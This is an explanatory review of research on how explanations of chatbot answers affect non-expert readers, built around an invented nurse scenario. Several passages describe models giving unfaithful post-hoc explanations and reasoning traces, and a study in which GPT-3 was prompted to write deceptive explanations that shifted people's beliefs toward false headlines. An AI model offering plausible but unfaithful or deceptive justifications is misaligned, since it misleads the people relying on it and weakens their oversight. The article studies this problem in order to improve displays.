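# How to present explanations of language-model output so that non-experts can act on safety information

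## What is an explanation of a model's output meant to let its reader do?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about subjects such as medicine, law and schoolwork. Wrong answers are often as fluent and assured as right ones, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its correctness. Developers therefore show other material beside the answer, such as written reasons, a record of intermediate text or a link to a source. These are all explanations in the broad sense, and the field that builds and studies them is called explainable AI.

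Most readers of these explanations are non-experts, meaning people without training in how AI models work. Here, "practitioner" means a non-expert who is highly skilled in another field, such as a nurse or a physician.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recall that early explainable AI aimed to raise users' trust in narrow systems that were reliable but opaque. Language models, by contrast, readily give readable explanations, with no guarantee that their answers are correct. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, still present explanation chiefly as a way to foster trust. But more trust helps someone who has to act on an answer only when the answer is right.

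### The forms an explanation takes on screen

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether a patient on a blood thinner may also take a certain painkiller, and the chatbot answers that the two drugs can be combined. The nurse does not know whether this is true. (The case is invented, as are the displays below.)

A post-hoc explanation is one the model writes after it has produced the answer, in order to justify it. Here, it would be a short paragraph under the answer explaining that different liver enzymes clear the two drugs, so neither raises the level of the other. This explanation could be accurate and still omit that both drugs make bleeding more likely. A two-sided explanation would also include the bleeding risk as a reason against the answer.

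A reasoning trace is the text that the model produces before it answers. Here it might run to several screens on the class of each drug, the usual doses and the patient's age, including false starts. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, instead of the full trace.

A word-highlighting explanation would show the nurse her own question with some words shaded, perhaps "low dose" darkly and "aged 81" hardly at all. The shading represents how much each word mattered to the output. In an attention highlight, the shading comes from the model's attention mechanism, the component that weights the input words against one another.

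A confidence cue is a phrase such as "I am fairly sure" or a figure such as 92%. The figure is informative only if about 92 of every 100 answers marked 92% are right, which researchers call calibration.

A source link would open the manufacturer's prescribing information, whereas a phrase like "according to prescribing guidelines" sounds like a source but gives the nurse nothing to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) counted both in real chatbot conversations. Of 368,644 answers with a claim that the user could have checked, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Even a working link only lets the reader check the claim, since the linked page may not support it.

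All of these displays concern a single answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish such "local" explanations from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. An activation display would show the nurse some information about those inner workings, for example as a gauge that software computes from the model's internal state. If the chatbot could enter the medication order itself, she might also see a permission prompt asking her to approve the order first.

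### Safety information and the action it should prompt

Safety information is anything shown to a user that should change what they do because an output may be wrong, an action may be harmful, or the model may not be behaving as expected. The nurse can respond in four ways: check the answer against a drug reference, reject it, stop something already under way, or ask someone, most likely the pharmacist. She has to check outside the chatbot because, as Biswas and Lin point out, typing "are you sure?" sends the question back to the system that made the claim.

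Regulators describe the reader's task in similar terms. The EU AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, disregard or override it, and halt the system. In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, sets out when software that advises health professionals, including registered nurses, falls outside medical-device regulation. One of four conditions is that the software is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. This condition concerns the software's intended purpose. A developer could sincerely intend independent review and still build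 a display that makes it less likely, so testing is needed to find out whether nurses who read the stated basis actually catch bad recommendations.

An explanation can help readers change the decisions they should change only if it differs between right and wrong answers in a way they can notice. If an explanation about liver enzymes would read equally well beside a correct answer and a dangerous one, it gives a nurse no more reason to phone the pharmacist about the dangerous answer than about the correct one.

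### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation of it, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

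Post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful because the model writes them separately from the computation they are supposed to describe. Reasoning traces can be unfaithful too, even though the model writes them before the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training contributes to the problem because developers tune models on human ratings of their responses, an objective that may conflict with faithful self-explanation.

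A reader cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgement to measure faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. When an explanation highlights words, they can delete the darkest ones and see whether the answer changes. If "low dose" mattered, deleting it should change the answer to the nurse's question. These tests rest on different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg say that any explanation simplifies and will depart from the model's reasoning somewhere, so they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

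Faithfulness is also different from usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning, but users would do better with them because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers. Conversely, a faithful account of a mistaken inference may look sound to someone who shares the mistake. The way to find out whether a display helps its readers is therefore to watch what they do.

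### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that a person reports, while reliance is acting on the output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes the distinction between trust and reliance from Lee and See, and argues that trust should be measured with rating scales and reliance by observing what people do.

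The nurse might distrust the chatbot and still rely on it because the ward is full and the pharmacist is not answering the phone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. Overreliance here means acting on output that is wrong. If the nurse does this, the patient receives the wrong drug combination regardless of how the nurse would have rated their trust in the chatbot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

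Most experiments observe whether a participant accepts an answer, which is an imperfect measure of reliance. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a person may agree with the output because she already held that view. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review include a design that deals with this problem by having participants decide once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can then count how often participants who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often those who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice. This method suits people who start with an opinion. A simpler design, in which participants see the answer and judge it right or wrong, is closer to the situation of a nurse who asks a chatbot because she has no opinion.

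### Four measures and an invented example

In that simpler design, the answer is right or wrong and the reader accepts or rejects it, so every judgement falls into one of four groups. The counts in these groups give four measures.

- Right-answer acceptance rate = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers
- Wrong-answer acceptance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted
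- Overall accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers

Palod and colleagues introduced false trust in this form. Despite its name, it measures behaviour rather than attitude. It is the number of wrong answers the reader accepted divided by the number of all answers the reader accepted, while the wrong-answer acceptance rate divides the same count by the number of all wrong answers.

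For example, we can compare one reader's decisions on 100 drug questions like the nurse's, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones, when the reader has no explanation and with each of two displays.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 (60%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 47% | 53% |
| Display A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 37 of 50 (74%) | 48% | 53% |
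| Display B | 35 of 50 (70%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 33% | 68% |

Display A persuades the reader without informing them, because they accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones and end up exactly as accurate as before. When half the answers are wrong, the reader's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and Display A leaves that gap at six percentage points. If a study had recorded only how often readers accepted right answers, or only how often they agreed with the chatbot, Display A would have looked like a success. Display B does inform the reader, because it widens the gap to 36 points.

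Signal detection theory, which studies how people separate a signal from noise, makes this contrast more exact. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted decisions and distinguishes sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person demands before accepting an answer. d′ is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong answers, after each rate is converted to its position on a standard normal curve. The reader's d′ is about 0.15 with no explanation, 0.20 with Display A, which mostly lowers the criterion, and 0.94 with Display B.

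False trust can mislead when reported alone. If a third display led readers to accept more answers, 45 right and 33 wrong, false trust would drop from 47% to 42% even though readers had accepted six more wrong answers. A reader who rejected nearly everything could also score very well on it. The two acceptance rates need to appear together because each shows a failure that can't be seen from the other. All four measures also depend on classing each answer as right or wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues object that chatbot output is often partly right. For example, "Yes, at a reduced dose" may be right about the combination but wrong about the dose.

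### What changes when wrong answers are rare

The 50 wrong answers in the example are far more than a good chatbot would give to routine questions. Palod and colleagues deliberately used the same proportion in their experiment, showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. With a nearly perfect model, people who accept every answer are almost always right, so every display looks good and researchers cannot tell which works better.

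The cost of this choice is that false trust depends on how often the model errs. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *w* the wrong-answer acceptance rate and *r* the right-answer acceptance rate, then

false trust = *e* × *w* ÷ (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*).

Suppose that only 5 answers in 100 are wrong and the reader's acceptance rates stay as they were.

| | Wrong answers accepted, of 5 | False trust | Overall accuracy |
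|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.7 | 4.5% | 59% |
| Display A | 3.7 | 4.6% | 77% |
| Display B | 1.7 | 2.5% | 70% |

If 5% of the answers were wrong instead of half, false trust with no explanation would fall from 47% to about 4.5%, even though readers would be no better at spotting errors. Someone who accepted every answer would score 5%. A false-trust figure from a study with half its answers wrong therefore does not show how often people go wrong in ordinary use.

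Readers are now more accurate overall with Display A, which only persuades. Most answers are right, so pushing readers to accept everything raises their average accuracy, even though they accept more than twice as many wrong answers as they do with Display B. Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Per 100 answers, readers using Display B reject about ten more right answers than those using Display A and accept two fewer wrong ones. If a rejection leads to a call to the pharmacist and a wrong acceptance can cause a patient to bleed, making five extra calls for each dangerous answer caught seems worthwhile. The same ratio would not be worthwhile for a chatbot that recommends films.

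The calculation assumes that the reader behaves the same way however rare bad answers are, which may be too generous. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average, and the miss rate fell as such cells became more common. Judging a chatbot's answers is a different task, but if the effect carries over, a nurse who has seen nineteen good answers in a row will be more likely to accept a bad twentieth than a study in which half the answers were wrong would suggest.

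## Why do people accept wrong answers more readily when an explanation comes with them?

Before chatbots were in common use, researchers knew that explanations can persuade people without informing them. Much of the earlier work studied classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a few categories. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and answered law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong.

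### What an added explanation does to acceptance

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report two studies of how these explanations affect readers. In June 2024 they watched 16 people use ChatGPT over video calls while thinking aloud. Each person answered one question on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any source ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant finally agreed with it. Average confidence in these nine answers was 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than the 5.97 for right answers that participants accepted.

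Participants then repeated the tasks with a list of suggested follow-up requests, such as for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons the answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight, so the extra exchanges raised people's confidence more often than they changed their answers. Sixteen people are too few for firm conclusions, and Kim and colleagues used the sessions mainly to learn what people look for in a response. Participants mentioned the explanation, sources, and whether ChatGPT contradicted itself.

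The second study tested these features in a controlled experiment. Kim and colleagues registered the design and analysis in advance and recruited 308 adults in the United States through an online platform. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Each question came with a prepared response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right four times and wrong four times. Half the responses included an explanation, and half included links to three web pages. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answer, explanation or none, and links or none once. The researchers did not tell participants how often Theta was wrong.

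Kim and colleagues generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT gave a paragraph of supporting detail in both cases. These explanations were strictly post-hoc, because the researchers chose each answer before ChatGPT produced reasons for it.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
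|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When shown only the answer, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of hard questions, for which the wrong answer probably sounded more plausible. The useful comparison is therefore between rows. Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. With sources, the increases were 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Averaged over both situations, they were about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones.

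In the researchers' statistical model, an explanation without sources multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8. They found no significant difference in this effect between right and wrong answers. Display A in the invented drug example had a similar effect, making readers more likely to accept an answer without helping them judge whether it was right.

Participants' ratings suggest that this happens because an explanation makes a wrong answer seem as well justified as a right one. On a seven-point scale for how well the response justified its answer, answers with an explanation averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. Without explanations or sources, the averages were 2.58 for right answers and 2.81 for wrong ones.

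Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Participants could write a question for Theta, although they would not see a reply. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65.3% wrote one if the answer came without an explanation or sources, compared with 27.6% if it came with an explanation. Confidence in the wrong answer was also higher with an explanation, at 5.47 out of seven rather than 4.92. The best protection for someone like the nurse is a phone call to the pharmacist, so a display that satisfies her too early may do more harm than the acceptance rates show.

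### Explanations that argue for a falsehood

Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations, but their participants all knew little about the questions. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how far explanations shift beliefs people already hold. In the study, 589 people in the United States each saw 20 news headlines, some true and some false. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. About half the feedback was wrong.

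The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either a label alone ("This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE") or a label with an explanation. The groups had 289 and 300 people respectively, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, wrote the explanations by completing both "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for every headline, which produced one honest explanation and one that the researchers called deceptive. For a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3 wrote an honest explanation that the organisation had announced no such event and a deceptive one that described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities. The researchers ranked the completions,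 checked their facts and logic by hand, and kept 28 headlines with one explanation of each kind.

The table below gives average belief after the feedback, calculated from the regression results in the 2025 paper.

| Feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
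| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the change in belief came from the label. Compared with a correct label, a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. Adding a deceptive explanation increased each effect by about a quarter of a point. Participants who saw only wrong labels still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but those who also read deceptive explanations believed false headlines more.

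The paper's text gives larger figures for true headlines, a fall of 1.72 caused by the wrong label and a further 0.72 caused by the explanation. Those figures are interaction terms in the regression, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differed from the effect on false ones, so they overstate how much belief in true headlines fell.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not registered this comparison in advance. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotionally charged. Part of the difference could also arise because wrong advice has more room to change a roughly correct belief. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after honest feedback but down by three after deceptive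 feedback.

The result also did not extend to trivia. When another 610 people rated trivia items under the same conditions, a wrong label raised belief in false items by 1.19 points, but explanations made no significant difference beyond the label. The trivia materials may have been flawed. An example in the 2024 version marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. Whatever the reason for the null result, the added effect of a deceptive explanation is established here only for one set of 28 headlines, not for misinformation in general.

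People who did well on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone stops to question an intuitive answer, were not measurably better protected. Participants' reported trust in AI did not explain the additional effect of explanations either, though those who reported more trust showed larger shifts after wrong labels.

### Flaws that a reader can see

Some wrong explanations contain contradictions that a reader could notice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another included the claim that skin contains more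 water than the lungs do, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Without an explanation, they accepted 73.2%, averaged over responses with and without sources. A visible contradiction therefore lowered acceptance to about the level seen when Theta gave no explanation. The researchers had planned this analysis but had not chosen which explanations would be inconsistent, and three questions may differ from the other nine in ways unrelated to the contradictions. Even with inconsistent explanations, participants accepted about seven in ten wrong answers, although they could have caught the mistake by comparing two numbers in one paragraph.

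Danry and colleagues studied a related flaw, logical invalidity. They called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. Suppose a chatbot told the nurse that two drugs are safe together because both come as tablets. Both drugs do come as tablets, but that doesn't show they are safe together, so the explanation is invalid. When the system gave deceptive explanations for false headlines, people believed the headlines less if the explanations were invalid than if they were valid. Danry and colleagues reported a difference of 0.35 points (p = 0.02), though adding the relevant terms in their regression table gives about 0.23. For true headlines that the system wrongly called false, validity made no significant difference.

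Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help them resist misinformation. Their result supports this only indirectly, because the study included no teaching. The result does suggest that some readers notice when a reason fails to support a conclusion. They can do this without outside knowledge, just as readers of Theta's answer about Brazil could spot the problem from the numbers in front of them.

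Both findings concern errors that readers can see in the text itself. A valid argument from a false premise has no such flaw, and neither does a true but incomplete statement like the one about liver enzymes. If developers train a model to write more consistent prose without making its answers more accurate, they remove one of the few signs that readers were using to reject wrong answers.

### Sources and citations

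In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to sources was the only change that both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. With an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by only 1.7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 5.9. Participants spent 1.39 minutes on wrong answers that came with links, compared with 0.89 minutes on those with neither links nor an explanation. Forty-five people wrote afterwards that they had gone against Theta's answer when it conflicted with what they found in the sources.

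Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of final answers were correct if participants had clicked, compared with 24.2% if they had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful or doubtful people clicked more often. Even after opening at least one page, participants submitted Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time.

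The choice between showing sources alone and adding an explanation depends on how often the model errs. Participants who saw both accepted more answers, right and wrong, than those who saw only sources. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, showing both would give higher overall accuracy once more than about 57% of the model's answers were right. Any useful chatbot is right more often than that on ordinary questions. But for drug questions, where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, sources alone could remain the better choice even if the model were much more accurate than that.

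Kim and colleagues took their links from a commercial AI search engine and found them to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, but not all links are. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how links unrelated to the answer affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in every response from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one citation or five. Some participants saw citations from a web search on the text of the answer, while others saw links that belonged to earlier participants' questions.

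Ding and colleagues found that answers with citations earned higher trust ratings than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. The study also tracked how often participants checked a citation by holding the mouse over it to see its web address. They did this on 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Of the 197 people shown citations, 83 checked at least once.

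People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust on checking, but people may have checked the citations because they already doubted the answer. That explanation fits the theory Ding and colleagues take from the philosopher Annette Baier, which treats trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone. People may also have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant address. The same uncertainty applies to the ratings Kim and colleagues collected, in which participants rated responses lower for justification when they had opened the sources.

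Ding and colleagues recorded only trust, while Kim and colleagues recorded acceptance but used good links. Neither experiment put irrelevant links beside wrong answers and counted how often people accepted the answers, which is the situation that would worry a hospital most. Together, the results make it likely that the mere presence of a citation raises trust in nearly everyone who sees it, while its content can correct only the minority who check it.

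### The argument that explanations make checking cheaper

Other researchers argue that explanations fail in many experiments because they give people no good reason to read them closely. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer without checking. If following the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, accepting the answer unchecked is easiest.

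Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test how explanations affect overreliance. Participants had to find the right exit with help from a simulated AI system, and the explanation could show the route. Explanations reduced overreliance in a large maze, where tracing a marked route is far quicker than finding one. They made little difference in a small maze, which is easy to solve alone. The researchers also varied the effort needed to use the explanation and the reward for a right answer, and found that both affected reliance.

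Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the AI's answer is correct. Most explanations describe what influenced the system but don't let people check its answer. A route marked through a maze is an exception, because anyone can see whether the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall. If it does, the answer is right, however the system found it.

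The two accounts overlap, and a small calculation shows where they part. Let *c* be the time one check takes, *e* the share of answers that are wrong, and *k* the share of wrong answers that such a check would expose. Then

time spent checking per error caught = *c* ÷ (*e* × *k*).

If 5% of the chatbot's answers to the nurse are wrong and each check takes two minutes, she spends 40 minutes per error caught when checks expose every error, and 400 minutes when they expose only a tenth. Vasconcelos and colleagues focus mainly on reducing the time a check takes (*c*) and raising the benefit that makes that time worthwhile, while Fok and Weld focus on the share of errors a check exposes (*k*). When *k* is zero, saving time or increasing the reward won't help, because even a reader who studies the explanation carefully learns nothing about whether the answer is right.

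The nurse can read the paragraph on liver enzymes in ten seconds, but reading it would not reveal the omitted bleeding risk. Following a link to the entry for her patient's painkiller in the prescribing information would take longer, but she would learn much more.

Explanations seem to have helped people in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study that mainly examined whether language models can estimate how much one member of an online network trusts another. In a side experiment, 20 volunteers with basic mathematical knowledge and no background in the subject made the same kind of estimate. Each question showed a diagram of who trusted whom and how strongly, and asked for the trust level between two members. The volunteers answered 12 questions twice, once unaided and once with step-by-step reasoning from one of three language models. The researchers hid the model's final answer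 so that people would read the reasoning. With explanations, accuracy was 28.97% higher and confidence was 24.73% higher.

A study this small can show that explanations can help on a task like this one, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. If the 240 judgements in each condition were independent and about half were correct, chance alone could shift the difference by about nine percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because the judgements came from only 20 people and 12 questions, so they were not independent. It is also unclear whether the 28.97% increase is relative or in percentage points. Starting from 50%, accuracy would rise to about 64% if the increase is relative and to 79% if it is in percentage points.

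The study's design limits the conclusion more than its numbers do. Because the volunteers never saw the model's answer, they had no advice to accept or reject. The study compared working with a model's reasoning to working without it, whereas Kim and colleagues compared an answer with reasons to the same answer without them. Seeing every question twice could also have helped the volunteers, depending on the order. The reported gain is an average over all the explanations, so it could hide a large benefit from good reasoning and some harm from bad. Some of the reasoning may well have pointed to a wrong answer, since one of the models that supplied it matched the recorded trust level only about two thirds of the time in the paper's main tests on this network.

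Even so, the task meets Fok and Weld's requirement. The volunteers could check each step of the reasoning against the diagram in front of them, without needing to know anything else.

### Why reasons count even when nobody checks them

The accounts based on effort and verifiability explain fairly well where explanations help. People benefited when a route, a diagram or a pair of numbers let them check the answer using what was in front of them. The accounts also explain why Theta's explanations helped so little. Most contained facts that participants could not confirm from the text, and everyone in that experiment received the same $3.75, so participants gained little by being careful.

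Neither account explains why people accept more wrong answers when an explanation is added. A reader who ignores an explanation because checking it is impossible or too much work should behave as if it weren't there. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues accepted more wrong answers with explanations than without, so the explanations must have influenced them in some other way.

The most likely reason is that people take an explanation as a sign that whoever gives it knows the subject. Psychologists have seen a similar effect between people. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people found explanations with little content compelling, and suggest that readers who lack the time or knowledge to evaluate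 an explanation judge it by qualities such as fluency. A confident tone and greater length can also strengthen the impression that the source knows the subject.

Participants' comments fit this. Twenty-eight people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said this made the answer "too hard to trust". In the think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses were an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answer, though a few who knew more about language models firmly rejected this. The random citations are perhaps the clearest case, since links to pages about a different question still raised trust.

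Trusting a claim more when it comes with reasons is sensible among colleagues. A pharmacist who can explain why two drugs are safe together has probably looked into it, while one who can't may be guessing. It takes a person some effort to invent a detailed and plausible justification for a false claim, and they risk being found out. A language model can generate one as easily as it generates a justification for a true claim. Kim and colleagues obtained a justification for every wrong answer just by asking for one, and readers rated these as highly as the justifications for right answers. People still trust a model's answer more when it comes with reasons, even though the presence of reasons no longer helps them tell whether the answer is right.

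This account doesn't explain why adding explanations to the labels had no further effect on trivia items, where people should have been just as impressed by reasons. None of these studies tested it directly, either. One direct test would vary both how easily readers can check an explanation and how serious a mistake would be for them, then count how many right and wrong answers they accept. If the account is right, higher stakes should reduce acceptance of wrong answers much more when readers can check the explanation than when they can't.

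Expertise should also matter, because a nurse or physician can recognise a false premise that the general public would miss. But the only evidence on this from the headline experiment is that participants who told Danry and colleagues they knew more about a topic believed false headlines about it more after reading a deceptive explanation. Participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who follows a topic in the news lacks a practitioner's training. Still, the result shows that familiarity with a subject doesn't guarantee a sceptical reading.

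## Do attention highlights help practitioners?

Highlighted words should be useful to nurses and physicians, who know which details in a patient's record matter. If a model based its prediction on the wrong details, a practitioner could see this from the highlights and disregard the prediction. This works only if the highlighted words are the ones that influenced the prediction, and a designer makes several decisions about how to turn the model's computation into highlights.

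### How an attention weight becomes a highlight

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention is the step in which the model updates one token's numbers with information from other tokens. The model computes a new list, called a query, for the token it is updating, and another list, called a key, for every token it can draw on. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the total by the square root of the list's length. This gives each token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

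weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens.

The weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If the first score rose to 3, the second token's weight would fall to 0.11, although its own score had not changed. A token can therefore fade from a display just because another token's score went up.

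Each layer of a language model has several attention heads working in parallel, and every head gives each token its own set of weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports experiments on small open models, including Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads and therefore 512 sets of weights for a single token. A highlight can show only one number per word, so the designer has to discard or combine nearly all of them.

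The designer chooses which token's weights to show and which layer to take them from. Models that classify texts often add a marker token and make the prediction from its final numbers, so the marker's weights are a natural choice. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) used the weights from the final layer. By then, earlier layers have mixed information from other tokens into each token's numbers. A high weight on "with" may reflect what the model has gathered at that position from the surrounding words, but the reader sees only "with" in a dark shade.

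Carvallo and colleagues then averaged the weights over all heads. Suppose the nurse's question had only four words and the layer had only two heads.

| | "thinner" | "dose" | "81" | "with" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

A display of the top two words would highlight "thinner" and "dose" for the first head, "with" and "dose" for the second, and "with" and "thinner" for the average. All three displays would accurately show the same computation.

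The model often splits long words into pieces, so the designer of the highlights also has to choose how to combine the pieces' weights. If the three pieces of "anticoagulant" have weights of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, adding them gives 0.12 and averaging them gives 0.04. A neighbouring word with a weight of 0.06 would look less important than "anticoagulant" if the weights were added and more important if they were averaged.

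The designer's last two choices are the cut-off for highlighting and the colour scale. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) highlighted the 30% of words with the highest weights. A 500-word admission note would therefore have 150 highlighted words, whether the model's attention was concentrated on ten of them or spread almost evenly across the note. If the designer also gives the darkest shade to the highest weight in each text, a top weight of 0.02 in one note gets the same shade as a top weight of 0.40 in another.

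The screen doesn't show the averaging or the cut-off, so a nurse who sees no shading on her patient's age cannot tell whether the age hardly affected the answer or one of these steps removed the shading.

### The dispute over what the weights explain

Even a reader who knows all the designer's choices may not be able to tell whether a highlighted word affected the answer. A nurse who sees "low dose" in a dark shade will probably conclude that a higher dose would have changed the answer. Researchers have tested inferences like this by altering the attention weights or removing the words, but they disagree about what the results mean.

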